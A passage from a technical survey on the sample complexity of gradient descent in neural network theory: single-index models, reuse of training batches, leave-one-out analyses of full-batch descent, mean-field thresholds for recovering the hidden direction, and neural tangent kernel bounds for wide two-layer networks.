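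Damian, Nichani and colleagues closed the gap by averaging the loss over large random perturbations of $w$ before taking the gradient. Near $q=0$, this averaging shrinks the noise faster than the signal. For $k=3$ and $d=1000$, the sample size falls from a million to about 32,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Using each example twice

A bigger saving comes from taking two gradient steps on the same example. Suppose a neuron's output is small compared with the label, so the prediction error is about $-y$. The first step adds $\eta\,y\,\sigma'(w^\top x)\,x$ to the weights. With $\eta=c/d$ and $\|x\|^2\approx d$, this changes the inner product $w^\top x$ by about $c\,\sigma'(w^\top x)\,y$, which is of constant order and depends on the label. The same step changes the inner product with any other example by only order $1/\sqrt d$.

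The second step evaluates $\sigma'$ at the shifted point. Starting from $w=0$, and writing $b=c\,\sigma'(0)$, it adds

$$\eta\,y\,\sigma'(b\,y)\,x=\eta\Big(\sigma'(0)\,y+b\,\sigma''(0)\,y^2+\tfrac12b^2\sigma'''(0)\,y^3+\dots\Big)x .$$

So the second step acts like a first step on data with a new label, $y\,\sigma'(by)$, although the loss has not changed. The new label can have a lower information exponent. For $y=z^3-3z$ with $z=u^\top x$, the average of $yz$ is zero, so the original label has no linear correlation with the hidden direction. The average of $y^3z$ is 324, so the cubed label has a linear correlation with that direction and an information exponent of 1.

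Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* that two gradient steps on the same batch of order $d$ examples give weak recovery whenever some polynomial in the label correlates linearly with the hidden direction. They call the mechanism "hidden progress" because the first step may leave the weights' overlap with the hidden direction near zero while changing their inner products with the training inputs. In their simulations, with $d=5000$, 15,000 examples and the third Hermite polynomial as the link, the overlap became clearly positive after two steps on one batch but stayed at zero when every step used a fresh batch.

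Even links, such as $z^2$, are harder because every function of the label is also an even function of $z$ and so has no linear correlation with $z$. Dandi and colleagues proved that no finite number of steps on order $d$ examples gives weak recovery in this case.

Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) showed in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* that order $d$ examples, up to powers of $\log d$, are enough for all polynomial links, including even ones. They proved that for any such link, some power of the label has an information exponent of at most 2, or of 1 if the link is not even. Their algorithm draws fresh data after every two steps, so the fresh-sample argument still applies if each pair of steps is treated as one. The result disproved a 2023 conjecture that reusing data could do no better than $d^{k/2}$ examples.

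However, the guarantee is for a modified algorithm that trains the two layers one after the other, draws random coefficients for polynomial activations, and after each pair of steps pulls the weights back towards their previous values to limit the loss from rescaling. The constant in the sample size grows exponentially with the degree of the link.

### The generative exponent

*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) describes the limit of relabelling with the *generative exponent* $k^*$, the smallest information exponent that any square-integrable transformation of the label can achieve. Equivalently, $k^*$ is the smallest $j\ge1$ for which the average of $h_j(z)$ among examples with the same label is nonzero for some labels. The exponent $k^*$ is never larger than $k$, and for polynomial links it is at most 2.

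Relabelling can fail, for example with the link $z^2e^{-z^2}$. Given a label, $z^2$ can take two values, one below 1 and one above. Their probabilities are proportional to $1/|z^2-1|$, so the average of $z^2-1$ is zero for every label. The averages of $z$ and $z^3-3z$ are also zero, by symmetry. Therefore no transformation of the label can bring the exponent below 4, and $k^*=4$.

Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues proved that polynomial-time statistical-query algorithms, which may use averages of any function of input and label, need order $d^{k^*/2}$ examples when $k^*\ge2$. A separate lower bound for algorithms based on low-degree polynomials has the same order but depends on an unproved conjecture. Exhaustive search needs only order $d$ examples. Damian and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm that matches the lower bound, but it does not train a neural network.

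The table gives the sample sizes for $d=1000$, without constants and with logarithms only for the link $z^2$ in the one-pass column.

| Link | $k$ | $k^*$ | One pass, squared loss | With smoothing | Best efficient algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | not needed | 1,000 |
| $z^2$ | 2 | 2 | 6,900 | not needed | 1,000 |
| $z^3-3z$ | 3 | 1 | $10^6$ | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| $z^4-6z^2+3$ | 4 | 2 | $10^9$ | $10^6$ | 1,000 |
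| $z^2e^{-z^2}$ | 4 | 4 | $10^9$ | $10^6$ | $10^6$ |

### Can networks reach the best sample size?

For $k^*\ge3$, the two-step method of Lee and colleagues needs on the order of $d^{k^*-1}$ examples, well above $d^{k^*/2}$. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap, up to logarithmic factors, with a gradient-based method for two-layer networks that works for every $k^*$.

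The method relabels the examples, using a specially designed loss that transforms the labels, and smooths the gradients. The activation is a Hermite polynomial of degree $k^*$. At every step, the algorithm replaces each neuron's weights with many random copies that keep only a small component, of order $d^{-1/4}$, along the original weights, and averages the gradients over the copies. Most of the noise cancels because the copies are almost perpendicular to one another. Each step uses a fresh batch of order $d^{k^*/2}$ examples, up to logarithms, and the overlap grows by a constant factor per step, so order $\log d$ steps are enough.

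In simulations with the link $z^2e^{-z^2}$, the sample size needed to reach a given overlap grew roughly as $d^2$, as the theorem predicts for $k^*=4$. If $u$ has only $s$ nonzero coordinates, with $s$ well below $\sqrt d$, a variant of the method needs about $s^{k^*}$ examples.

So networks can reach the best sample size, but with an algorithm built for the purpose. The learner must know $k^*$ in advance to choose the loss and the activation, but does not need to know the link. The computation is also heavy, since the number of single-example gradients grows as $d^{k^*+1/2}$, which is about $3\times10^{13}$ for $d=1000$ and $k^*=4$.

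### The price of fresh data

A one-pass run takes one step per example, or one per batch, so the amount of data limits the number of steps. For the noiseless neuron, part of the proof fails on a second pass. The distance to $v$ still never grows, because that inequality holds for every example, including reused ones, and the sum of the $H_t$ over both passes is still at most 0.0078. But $w_t$ now depends on example $t$, so $H_t$ is no longer an unbiased estimate of $H(w_t)$, and the bound on the population risk stops improving even if the network keeps improving. Using each example twice can lower the sample size from $d^2$ to about $d$, but this alone does not settle whether full reuse of the data beats one pass in general.

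The other main limitation is the assumption about the inputs. The noiseless-neuron theorem needs only inputs of bounded norm for strictly increasing activations, but the sharp sample sizes for single-index models mostly rely on Gaussian inputs. The Hermite polynomials reduce the population risk to a function of the overlap only when the inputs are Gaussian, and this reduction makes a one-variable equation possible. For other inputs, the risk may depend on $w$ in other ways.

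Real datasets can also violate the assumption that each example is fresh. Dandi and colleagues point out that real examples are often strongly correlated, so near-copies of one example appear many times. A single pass over such data may then behave more like repeated use of the same batch.

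## Full-batch gradient descent, which reuses the same data

Full-batch gradient descent can take any number of steps on the same $n$ examples, but after the first step its weights depend on all of them, so the tail bounds used in the one-pass proofs no longer apply.

The usual test case is phase retrieval from a random start, with standard Gaussian inputs and a unit vector $v$. Scaled to keep the formulas short, the empirical risk is

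$$\hat F(w)=\frac1{4n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big((w^\top x_i)^2-(v^\top x_i)^2\big)^2 .$$

### The path with unlimited data

With unlimited data the gradient is $(3\|w\|^2-1)w-2(w^\top v)v$. Two numbers then describe the progress of the weights: the signal $a_t=w_t^\top v$ and the length $b_t$ of the part of $w_t$ perpendicular to $v$. With step size $\eta$ they follow

$$a_{t+1}=\big(1+3\eta(1-a_t^2-b_t^2)\big)\,a_t,\qquad b_{t+1}=\big(1+\eta(1-3a_t^2-3b_t^2)\big)\,b_t .$$

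A random start of norm 1 has a signal of about $1/\sqrt d$. For $d=1000$ and $\eta=0.1$, the recursion gives the following path.

| Step | Signal $a_t$ | Perpendicular part $b_t$ | Distance to $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 0.054 | 0.636 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 0.127 | 0.590 | 1.05 |
| 15 | 0.301 | 0.557 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.633 | 0.456 | 0.59 |
| 25 | 0.921 | 0.238 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 0.991 | 0.085 | 0.09 |

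The perpendicular part first shrinks towards $1/\sqrt3$, the radius of the sphere of saddle points. Near that sphere the signal grows by a factor of $1+2\eta$ per step, and once it is no longer small, the weights converge to $v$ geometrically. The search phase takes order $\log d$ steps. Increasing $d$ from 1000 to a million divides the starting signal by about 32 but adds only about 19 steps.

Experiments show much the same behaviour. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent with Random Initialization*, ran gradient descent with $n=10d$ examples and $d$ between 100 and 1000. The error stayed nearly flat for a few tens of steps, then fell geometrically, reaching five-digit accuracy within about 200 steps.

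### Noise at a fixed point and at the worst point

A finite sample adds noise to the gradient, and during the search the noise along $v$ matters most because the signal there is weak. Near the saddle sphere, the population gradient pulls the signal upwards with strength $2a_t$, which is 0.063 at the start for $d=1000$. At a point chosen independently of the data, the noise along $v$ has a standard deviation of about $1.9/\sqrt n$, or 0.019 for 10,000 examples. The pull is of order $1/\sqrt d$ and the noise is of order $1/\sqrt n$. If the weights were independent of the data, a large enough multiple of $d$ examples would therefore suffice, up to logarithms.

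At other points the noise is far larger. If $w$ is the unit vector along the first input, then $w^\top x_1\approx\sqrt d$. When $v^\top x_1=1$, that one example contributes about $d^{3/2}/n$ to the gradient along $v$. For the same $n$ and $d$ this is 3.2, or 50 times the pull. A proof that uses the independent-point estimate therefore has to show that gradient descent never visits such points.

Uniform convergence of gradients can't show that full-batch gradient descent needs as few examples as one-pass stochastic gradient descent. Even for well-behaved losses, the largest gap between the empirical and population gradients over a ball is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, which falls below a pull of $1/\sqrt d$ only when $n$ exceeds order $d^2$. For a link with information exponent $k\ge2$, the pull at a random start is of order $d^{-(k-1)/2}$, so the same comparison gives $d^k$ examples, whereas one-pass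 stochastic gradient descent needs about $d^{k-1}$. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* that this is why analyses of full-batch gradient descent often required more data than analyses of one pass. The extra factor of $d$ arises because uniform convergence bounds the gap at every weight vector in the ball, although the algorithm visits only a few.

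### Leaving one example out

Statisticians had used leave-one-out arguments to study robust regression. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Regularization in Nonconvex Statistical Estimation*, applied the idea to the path of gradient descent. For each example $i$, the proof considers a hypothetical second run with the same starting point and step size that never uses example $i$. Its weights $w_t^{(i)}$ are independent of $x_i$, so if the two runs stay close, the real weights are nearly independent of $x_i$.

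For phase retrieval, the argument goes step by step. Because $w_t^{(i)}$ is independent of $x_i$, their inner product is Gaussian with standard deviation $\|w_t^{(i)}\|$. With weights of norm 1 and 10,000 examples, the largest of these inner products is only about 4, whereas the worst point above has $w^\top x_1\approx32$. The gap between the two runs changes as

$$w_{t+1}-w_{t+1}^{(i)}=(I-\eta H)\big(w_t-w_t^{(i)}\big)-\frac\eta n\,\nabla\ell_i\big(w_t^{(i)}\big),$$

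where $H$ is the Hessian of $\hat F$ averaged over the segment between the two weight vectors and $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. The last term is the push that only the real run receives. Its length is of order $\eta\sqrt d/n$, up to logarithms, because the inner product inside it is small. If the gap stays of order $\sqrt d/n$, then

$$|w_t^\top x_i|\le|x_i^\top w_t^{(i)}|+\|x_i\|\,\|w_t-w_t^{(i)}\|$$

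is also small, since $\|x_i\|\approx\sqrt d$ makes the last product of order $d/n$. With small inner products the Hessian stays moderate at the next step, and the induction continues. Researchers call weights with this property *incoherent* with the inputs.

Ma and colleagues started gradient descent close to the solution, at the leading eigenvector of a matrix built from the data. Around this *spectral* start, the risk is convex in the directions that matter, so gradient steps shrink the gap between the runs. From a random start, the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue along $v$, and any gap in that direction grows by a factor of $1+2\eta$ per step. But the signal grows at the same rate, and one example contributes only order $1/n$ along $v$, compared with a starting signal of $1/\sqrt d$, so the gap remains a small fraction of the signal throughout the search.

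Chen and colleagues also had to control the noise along $v$, which is a sum over all $n$ examples. Leaving out one example bounds the size of each term, but the sum is small only if terms of opposite sign cancel. The proof shows that they do with another imaginary run, in which a coin flip for each example decides whether to reverse the input's component along $v$. The labels do not change, because they depend only on the square of that component. This run contains no information about the original signs, so given the run they are still fair coin flips, and the terms cancel down to order $1/\sqrt n$. A last family of runs both flips the signs and leaves out an example.

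The resulting theorem covers plain gradient descent with a constant step size $\eta$ and no fresh data. If $n\ge C\,d\log^{13}n$, the iterates from a random start come within any small fixed distance of $v$ or $-v$ in order $\log d$ steps, and each later step multiplies the distance by at most $1-\eta/2$. The start should have about the same norm as $v$, which the learner can estimate because the average label is close to $\|v\|^2$. The probability of failure is of order $1/\sqrt{\log d}$, mainly because a random start is sometimes unusually close to perpendicular to $v$.

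The thirteenth power makes the condition far too strict for real sample sizes. With $C=1$ and $d=1000$, it requires about $10^{26}$ examples, while the simulations succeeded with 10,000. Chen and colleagues expect that sharper probabilistic tools would lower the power. The current theorem shows that reusing the data increases the number of examples needed by at most logarithmic factors over the one-pass requirement of order $d\log d$, but it does not show that reuse saves any data.

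### Why the steps can be larger

The usual rule keeps the step size below one over the largest curvature in the region where the weights may move. In phase retrieval, the worst point again makes this limit very small. At the unit vector along one input, the curvature of the empirical risk is about $3d^2/n$, which is 300 for $d=1000$ and $n=10{,}000$, so the rule allows a step size of only 0.0033. The lowest curvature near $v$ is about 2, so each step would multiply the error by about 0.993, and gaining five digits of accuracy would take around 1,700 steps.

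On the actual path, $(w_t^\top x_i)^2$ is at most about 18, so a single example adds at most about 5.5 to the curvature. This is comparable to the largest curvature of the population risk at $v$, which is 6. A step size of 0.1 is then safe. Each step multiplies the error by about 0.8, so five digits of accuracy take around 50 steps.

Ma and colleagues called this *implicit regularisation*. Before their work, algorithms for such problems often trimmed unusual examples or projected the weights back into a safe region, and the step sizes recommended in theory for plain gradient descent were very small. They proved that gradient descent stays in the safe region without trimming or projection, both for phase retrieval and for *matrix completion*, the task of filling in missing entries of a low-rank matrix.

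Worst-case bounds weaken general theories of escape from saddle points even more. Chen and colleagues applied one such theory to phase retrieval with $n$ of order $d$ up to logarithms. The resulting upper bound on the number of steps needed to reach the neighbourhood of $v$ is of order $d^3$, or a billion for $d=1000$, because the theory has to treat gradients and Hessians as changing everywhere as fast as they do at the worst point.

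### A deterministic path for many kinds of input

Chen and colleagues' proof depends on Gaussian inputs and on the particular form of phase retrieval. *Long-Time Dynamics and Universality of Nonconvex Gradient Descent* (Han, 2025) extends the approach to general single-index models. The inputs need only have independent sub-Gaussian entries with mean 0 and variance 1. The label can be any sufficiently smooth function of $v^\top x$ and noise, and the loss can be nonconvex. The main requirement is a large $n/d$.

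Han compares the weights $w_t$ with a path $u_t$ that starts at the same point and does not depend on the data:

$$u_{t+1}=(1-\eta\tau_t)\,u_t+\eta\,\delta_t\,v .$$

For a neuron with activation $\sigma$, squared loss and a noisy teacher, the two scalars are

$$\tau_t=\mathbb E\big[\sigma'(p)^2+(\sigma(p)-\sigma(q))\,\sigma''(p)\big],\qquad\delta_t=\mathbb E\big[\sigma'(p)\,\sigma'(q)\big],$$

where $p=u_t^\top z$ and $q=v^\top z$ for a standard Gaussian $z$. The pair $(p,q)$ is jointly Gaussian, so its distribution depends only on $\|u_t\|$, $\|v\|$ and $u_t^\top v$. The path $u_t$ is gradient descent on the population risk for Gaussian inputs, written in a form that takes two numbers per step. With $\sigma(z)=z^2$ it reproduces the recursion for $a_t$ and $b_t$, apart from a rescaling of the step size.

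With high probability,

$$\|w_t-u_t\|\le\frac{M_t\,\log^c d}{\sqrt{\min(d,\,n/d)}}$$

for some constant $c$. The term $n/d$ comes from sampling error and the term $d$ from inputs that are not Gaussian. The factor $M_t$ measures how much the errors of early steps have grown by step $t$. In general it can grow exponentially, so the bound is useful for up to a small multiple of $\log d$ steps. Han notes that nothing longer is possible without further assumptions, because nonconvex gradient descent may diverge soon afterwards. The same analysis bounds every $|w_t^\top x_i|$ by $M_t$ times a power of $\log d$, so incoherence is not special to phase retrieval or to Gaussian inputs.

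If the deterministic path converges to $v$, the errors stop growing and the bound holds for as many as $n^{100}$ steps. With activations whose slope is positive on every bounded interval, such as the logistic function, there is essentially no search phase, and $w_t$ approaches $v$ geometrically until its distance is of order $1/\sqrt{\min(d,n/d)}$, up to logarithms. This is a weaker bound on the end point than the $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$ of Mei and colleagues, which can fall below $1/\sqrt d$. However, Han's theorem also gives the position at every earlier step.

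A learner can use this to predict a run without any data. The calculation uses the activation, the norm of $v$, the step size and a guess for the starting overlap, and the amount of computation does not depend on $n$ or $d$. Han tested the prediction with $n=10{,}000$ and $d=300$ for three activations. The predicted correlation between $w_t$ and $v$ closely matched the true one for Gaussian inputs, random signs and skewed inputs drawn from an exponential distribution.

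Phase retrieval from a random start is harder, because its search phase lasts order $\log d$ steps and multiplies errors along $v$ by about $\sqrt d$. Chen and colleagues showed that, for Gaussian inputs, the special structure of the problem limits these errors. For other inputs, Han assumes that $n$ is of order $d^2$, up to logarithms, and that the third moment of each entry is zero. The direction $v$ must also be spread over many coordinates, since otherwise the problem can be unsolvable. For example, if the inputs consist of random signs and $v$ is the first unit vector, every label equals 1.

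In Han's simulations with 3,000 examples, runs with random-sign inputs behaved like runs with Gaussian inputs at $d=50$ but not at $d=100$ or $150$. Runs with exponential inputs differed from the Gaussian case at all three sizes. Gaussian theory is therefore less reliable for the search phase than for runs that start with a clear signal.

### When the ratio of data to dimension stays fixed

If $n/d$ stays fixed as both grow, the weights no longer concentrate around a deterministic path. One gradient step on example $i$ changes $w^\top x_i$ by about $-\eta\,(d/n)$ times the slope of the loss on that example, because $\|x_i\|^2\approx d$. For $n=10d$, this direct effect is a tenth of $\eta$ times the slope at every step, and it accumulates. After $t$ steps a typical inner product is

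$$w_t^\top x_i\approx W_t-\frac dn\sum_{s<t}R(t,s)\,f_s .$$

Here $W_t$ is a Gaussian variable corresponding to the run without example $i$, $f_s$ is the step size times the slope of the loss on example $i$ at step $s$, and $R(t,s)$ is the share of $f_s$ that remains at step $t$. One-pass stochastic gradient descent has no such memory term. In full-batch gradient descent the term is negligible when $n/d$ is large, and Han proved that the deterministic path then remains.

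*Dynamical mean-field theory* consists of this equation, a matching one for a typical coordinate of the weights, and equations that determine $R$ and the covariances of the Gaussian variables from averages over solutions of the first two. Physicists developed the theory in the early 1980s to study disordered magnets. A rigorous version for gradient descent dates from 2021. A computer can solve the equations forward in time with an amount of computation that does not depend on $n$ or $d$.

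The theory describes a constant number of steps as $n$ and $d$ grow. A random start has a signal of $1/\sqrt d$, which is zero in this limit and stays zero in the equations. The search phase takes order $\log d$ steps, so the theory does not cover it. Chen and Shen (2025), in *Learning single index model with gradient descent*, avoided the problem with a spectral start, which already has a constant overlap with $v$. They derived the mean-field equations for this start and showed that if the run soon enters and stays in a region where the risk is well-conditioned, the equations converge and give the exact distribution of the end point. Noiseless phase retrieval with a regularised squared loss satisfies this condition for large enough $n/d$.

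### Removing the logarithm

Two steps on the same batch have a relabelling effect, but it does not remove the logarithm from the one-pass sample requirement of order $d\log d$, because the phase-retrieval link is even. Kovačević and colleagues asked whether many steps on the same data can remove it. They began with the *correlation loss*, $-\frac1n\sum_iy_i\,\sigma(w^\top x_i)$, and kept $w$ on the unit sphere. They analysed *gradient flow*, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero.

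With $\sigma(z)=z^2$ the answer is no. The gradient is $-Aw$ with the fixed matrix

$$A=\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^ny_i\,x_ix_i^\top,$$

so the flow is a continuous version of power iteration and ends at the leading eigenvector of $A$. The population version of $A$ has eigenvalue 6 along $v$ and 2 in every other direction. But the largest of $n$ labels is about $2\ln n$, and the example that carries it adds an eigenvalue of roughly $4(d/n)\ln n$ along its own input. At $n=5d$ this exceeds 6 once $n$ passes about 1,800, and at $n=10d$ only once $n$ passes about 3 million. In the limit the extreme examples always win if $n$ grows more slowly than $d\log d$, and Kovačević and colleagues proved that the overlap with $v$ then tends to zero. In this case full-batch training has no advantage over one pass.

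Capping the activation changes the result. Let $\sigma(z)$ equal $z^2$ up to $z^2=M$ and then level off smoothly, for the labels as well as for the learner. No label is then larger than a constant. With $n\ge CM^4d$ examples and a random start, the flow converges to a direction whose overlap with $v$ is at least

$$1-C\big(e^{-M/2}+(d/n)^{1/5}\big).$$

The cap leaves the information exponent at 2, so by the lower bound of Ben Arous and colleagues, one-pass stochastic gradient descent on the same capped problem still needs order $d\log d$ examples. That bound covers the correlation loss with step sizes up to order $1/d$, the largest for which their analysis is stable. The separation therefore holds for this standard form of one-pass training, but a cleverer one-pass method might need fewer examples.

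The proof is a landscape argument. The cap makes the matrix depend on the weights, so the gradient is $-A(w)w$. With high probability, for every $w$ on the sphere at once, $A(w)$ has one eigenvalue near 6, the others near or below 2, and a leading eigenvector close to $v$. This is again uniform convergence, but the error only has to stay below a constant, which takes order $d$ examples. Every end point of the flow is an eigenvector of its own $A(w)$. Those that are not leading eigenvectors are strict saddles, which a random start avoids with probability 1, so the flow ends at a leading eigenvector. The argument does not bound how long the flow takes, because the error in $A(w)$ is about $\sqrt d$ times the starting overlap.

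To bound the number of steps, Kovačević and colleagues analysed ordinary gradient descent on the squared loss, with the activation $\min(z^2,M)$ and random initial weights of norm $d^{-15}$. While the weights are this small, the network's outputs are negligible next to the labels, so each step is a step of power iteration on the fixed matrix $A$. The component along the leading eigenvector $v$ grows by a factor of about $1+6\eta$ per step, and the rest by about $1+2\eta$. After order $(\log d)/\eta$ steps, the weights point almost along $v$, although their norm is still very small. The proof avoids the $d^2$ of the older analyses because it needs no uniform bound over weight vectors in this phase.

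The weights then grow until their norm is comparable to that of $v$. By then the angle to $v$ is a small constant, the pull of the population gradient is no longer of order $1/\sqrt d$, and uniform bounds with a constant error are precise enough. In the last phase $\langle\nabla\hat F(w),w-v\rangle$ is at least a constant times $\|w-v\|^2$, so the distance to $v$ shrinks geometrically. With $n\ge CM^4d$ examples, gradient descent therefore achieves strong recovery of $\pm v$ after a search of order $\log d$ steps, with probability at least $1-2/d^2$.

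The initial norm of $d^{-15}$ was chosen to make the proof easier. The proof runs the first phase for about $1.5(\ln d)/\eta$ steps, long enough for the norm to grow by a factor of about $d^9$. The simulations started from a norm of $d^{-2}$ with $n=10d$ and $M=8$, and the number of steps needed to reach a given overlap grew in proportion to $\log d$. Without the cap, gradient descent may still succeed at a fixed ratio $n/d$, but this is harder to prove because, as Liu and colleagues showed, single examples create negative curvature near $v$.

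### The threshold for one GeLU neuron

A sample size of order $d$ could mean $d/2$ examples or $1000d$. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, calculated the constant for specific networks. In their simplest example, the labels are again $(v^\top x)^2$ without noise. The learner trains a single neuron with the GeLU activation, a smooth relative of the ReLU defined by $\sigma(z)=z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. The loss is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear beyond that.

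Their theory predicts that full-batch gradient descent from a random start finds the hidden direction only if $n/d$ is above about 6.0. The best spectral method needs a ratio of only 0.5, below which no method achieves weak recovery. For $d=1000$, gradient descent needs about 6,000 examples and the spectral method needs 500. These thresholds concern only finding the direction. A GeLU neuron cannot fit a symmetric function such as $z^2$, so the training loss stays well above zero even when gradient descent finds the direction.

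Montanari and Wang tested the prediction for $d$ between 1000 and 4000, with 60 runs for each setting, counting a run as successful if the correlation was at least 0.5. The success rate rose from near 0 to near 1 around $n/d=6$. The same neuron needed about a fifth as much data when started from the best spectral estimate instead of at random, so most of the excess over $n/d=0.5$ comes from the search phase.

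The explanation has two stages. In a constant number of steps, gradient descent learns nothing about $v$, but it does fit the training labels to some extent. The gradient then becomes small, and further progress depends on whether the Hessian at the current weights has a direction of negative curvature that points towards $v$. For a single neuron the Hessian is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^ng(y_i,w_t^\top x_i)\,x_ix_i^\top,$$

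where $g$ depends on the loss and the activation. When $n/d$ is large enough, this matrix has one negative eigenvalue separate from all the others, and its eigenvector has a constant overlap with $v$. When $n/d$ is too small, no eigenvector at the bottom of the spectrum carries information about $v$.

The difficulty is again that $w_t$ depends on the inputs in the matrix. To handle this, Montanari and Wang use conditioning rather than independent copies of the run. The first $t$ steps of gradient descent on one neuron depend on the inputs only through a few linear combinations. Conditional on these, the rest of the Gaussian data is distributed as if freshly drawn, so the Hessian equals a matrix with fresh inputs plus a correction whose rank depends only on $t$. The mean-field equations give the distribution of the weights $g$.

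The threshold depends on when one examines the Hessian.

| Steps of training | GeLU | $9(1-e^{-z^2/9})$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.35 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 5.85 | 3.2 |
| extrapolated limit | 6.05 | 3.6 |

The second activation behaves like $z^2$ near zero and levels off at 9. It needs less data than the GeLU, and its simulated runs also began to succeed near the predicted ratio of 3.6. For both activations, the threshold rises during training, so early fitting makes the direction harder to find.

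Montanari and Wang proved that the weights learn nothing about $v$ in any fixed number of steps. They also proved the formula for the Hessian's threshold after any fixed number of steps and, if the mean-field process converges, its limit for long training. The proof assumes a loss with a continuous second derivative, which the Huber loss does not quite have. Predicting the outcome of training from the Hessian is heuristic. It assumes that over the order $\log d$ steps of the search, the weights follow a direction of negative curvature whenever one exists and otherwise never find $v$. The simulations support this, but it has not been proved. The values 6.0 and 3.6 come from numerical solutions of the equations, extrapolated from the first few dozen steps.

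The two stages also produce *grokking*, in which the test loss falls abruptly long after the training loss has fallen. With $d=5000$ and $n/d=15$, the GeLU neuron's training loss fell first, while its test loss stayed high until about step 100 and then dropped. At $n/d=10$ the drop took about 300 steps, because the negative eigenvalue is closer to the rest of the spectrum and gives a weaker push. At $n/d=5$, below the threshold, the test loss never dropped, and at $n/d=50$ learning was so fast that the delay was hard to see.

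The gap between 6.0 and 0.5 remains because the spectral method that gradient descent implements is not the best one. A spectral method weights each example according to its label and takes an extreme eigenvector of the resulting matrix. In the best method, the weights are suited to the link. In gradient descent, they are determined through $g$ by the activation, the loss, the step size and the early fitting. Montanari and Wang show that the resulting method is in general worse than the optimum.

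## Two-layer and deeper networks

A two-layer network with $m$ neurons and $d$ inputs has $md$ first-layer weights. With 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, that is 100,000 weights, but $n = 10{,}000$ training examples impose only 10,000 conditions on them, so a surface of weight vectors can fit the data exactly. On that surface, the Hessian of the squared loss is an average of $n$ rank-one matrices, so the loss has zero curvature in at least 90,000 directions. The landscape theorems for a single neuron do not apply here because they rely on a unique minimum with positive curvature.

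For an agnostic neuron, the sampling part of the excess risk was easy to bound and the optimisation part was hard. For a wide network, the sampling part is the harder one. Training can usually bring the loss near zero, but it can do so for random labels too, so a uniform bound over all the weights is vacuous. A useful guarantee has to depend on what happens during training.

### Weights that stay near their start

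The oldest of these guarantees rely on an output scale at which no neuron has to move far. Take

$$f(x;W)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{s=1}^m a_s\,\sigma(w_s^\top x),$$

with ReLU activations and inputs of norm 1. A coin flip sets each $a_s$ to $+1$ or $-1$ for good, the weights $w_s$ start as standard Gaussian vectors, and training changes only these. If every active neuron moves by $1/\sqrt m$ in the direction $a_sx$, the output at $x$ changes by about ½. With a million neurons, each moves by only 0.001.

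The gradient of a ReLU neuron's output depends on $w_s$ only through the sign of $w_s^\top x$. Moving $w_s$ by a distance $r$ can change this sign only if $|w_s^\top x|\le r$ at the start, which holds for a fraction of about $0.8r$ of the neurons. So if all the weight vectors move only a short distance, the gradient of the network's output hardly changes, and the network is nearly linear in its weights. Training then resembles fitting a linear model whose features are the gradients at the start. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced this view in 2018 and called the inner product of two inputs' gradients the *neural tangent kernel*. Methods that fit a linear model on fixed features are called kernel methods.

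In an early result, Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018) proved that gradient descent brings the squared training loss to zero if the width $m$ is of order $n^6$, which is $10^{24}$ neurons for 10,000 examples. For classification, Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, reduced the required width to polylogarithmic in $n$.

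Their labels are $\pm1$, and the training loss $\hat F$ is the average of $\ln(1+e^{-yf(x)})$. They assume a *margin* $\gamma>0$. For some function $\bar v$ that assigns to each starting weight $z$ a direction of length at most 1, almost every example must satisfy

$$y\;\mathbb E_z\big[\mathbf 1\{z^\top x>0\}\;\bar v(z)^\top x\big]\ge\gamma,$$

where $z$ is a standard Gaussian. In other words, there is one way of moving all the neurons that pushes every output towards its correct label. The margin can never exceed ½, because only half of the neurons are active on any input. If a linear classifier separates the data with margin $\gamma_0$, then $\gamma$ is at least $\gamma_0/2$.

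### The proof near the start

The proof has the same structure as the one for a single neuron, with a reference point in place of the best neuron $v$. The reference $\bar W$ is the starting weights plus $\lambda$ times the direction that $\bar v$ provides, and its distance from the start is at most $\lambda$. The ReLU satisfies $\langle\nabla_Wf,W\rangle=f$, and the loss is convex in the output, so

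$$\langle\nabla\hat F(W_t),W_t-\bar W\rangle\ge\hat F(W_t)-\hat F_t(\bar W),$$

where $\hat F_t$ is the loss of the network linearised at $W_t$. The squared gradient norm is at most $\hat F(W_t)$. For step sizes up to 1, this gives

$$\|W_t-\bar W\|^2-\|W_{t+1}-\bar W\|^2\ge\eta\big[\hat F(W_t)-2\hat F_t(\bar W)\big].$$

If few neurons have changed sign, the margin remains and $\hat F_t(\bar W)$ is at most $\varepsilon/4$. Summing over $T=2\lambda^2/(\eta\varepsilon)$ steps then bounds the average training loss by $\varepsilon$. The same inequality limits the total length of the steps, so each neuron moves by at most $4\lambda/(\gamma\sqrt m)$. At the smallest width the theorem allows, this bound is $\gamma^2/16$, and at most about 1.3% of the neurons can change sign on a typical input.

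Uniform convergence is now needed only over networks whose neurons have each moved by at most $\rho=4\lambda/(\gamma\sqrt m)$. The Rademacher calculation for a single neuron does not depend on the centre of the ball, so each neuron contributes at most $\rho/\sqrt n$. Summing over the $m$ neurons with the factor $1/\sqrt m$ gives $\sqrt m\,\rho/\sqrt n=4\lambda/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, which does not depend on the width. Since $\lambda$ is of order $1/\gamma$ up to logarithms, the probability of misclassifying a new example is at most of order $1/(\gamma^2\sqrt n)$. The guarantee covers the iterate with the smallest training loss, which the learner can identify.

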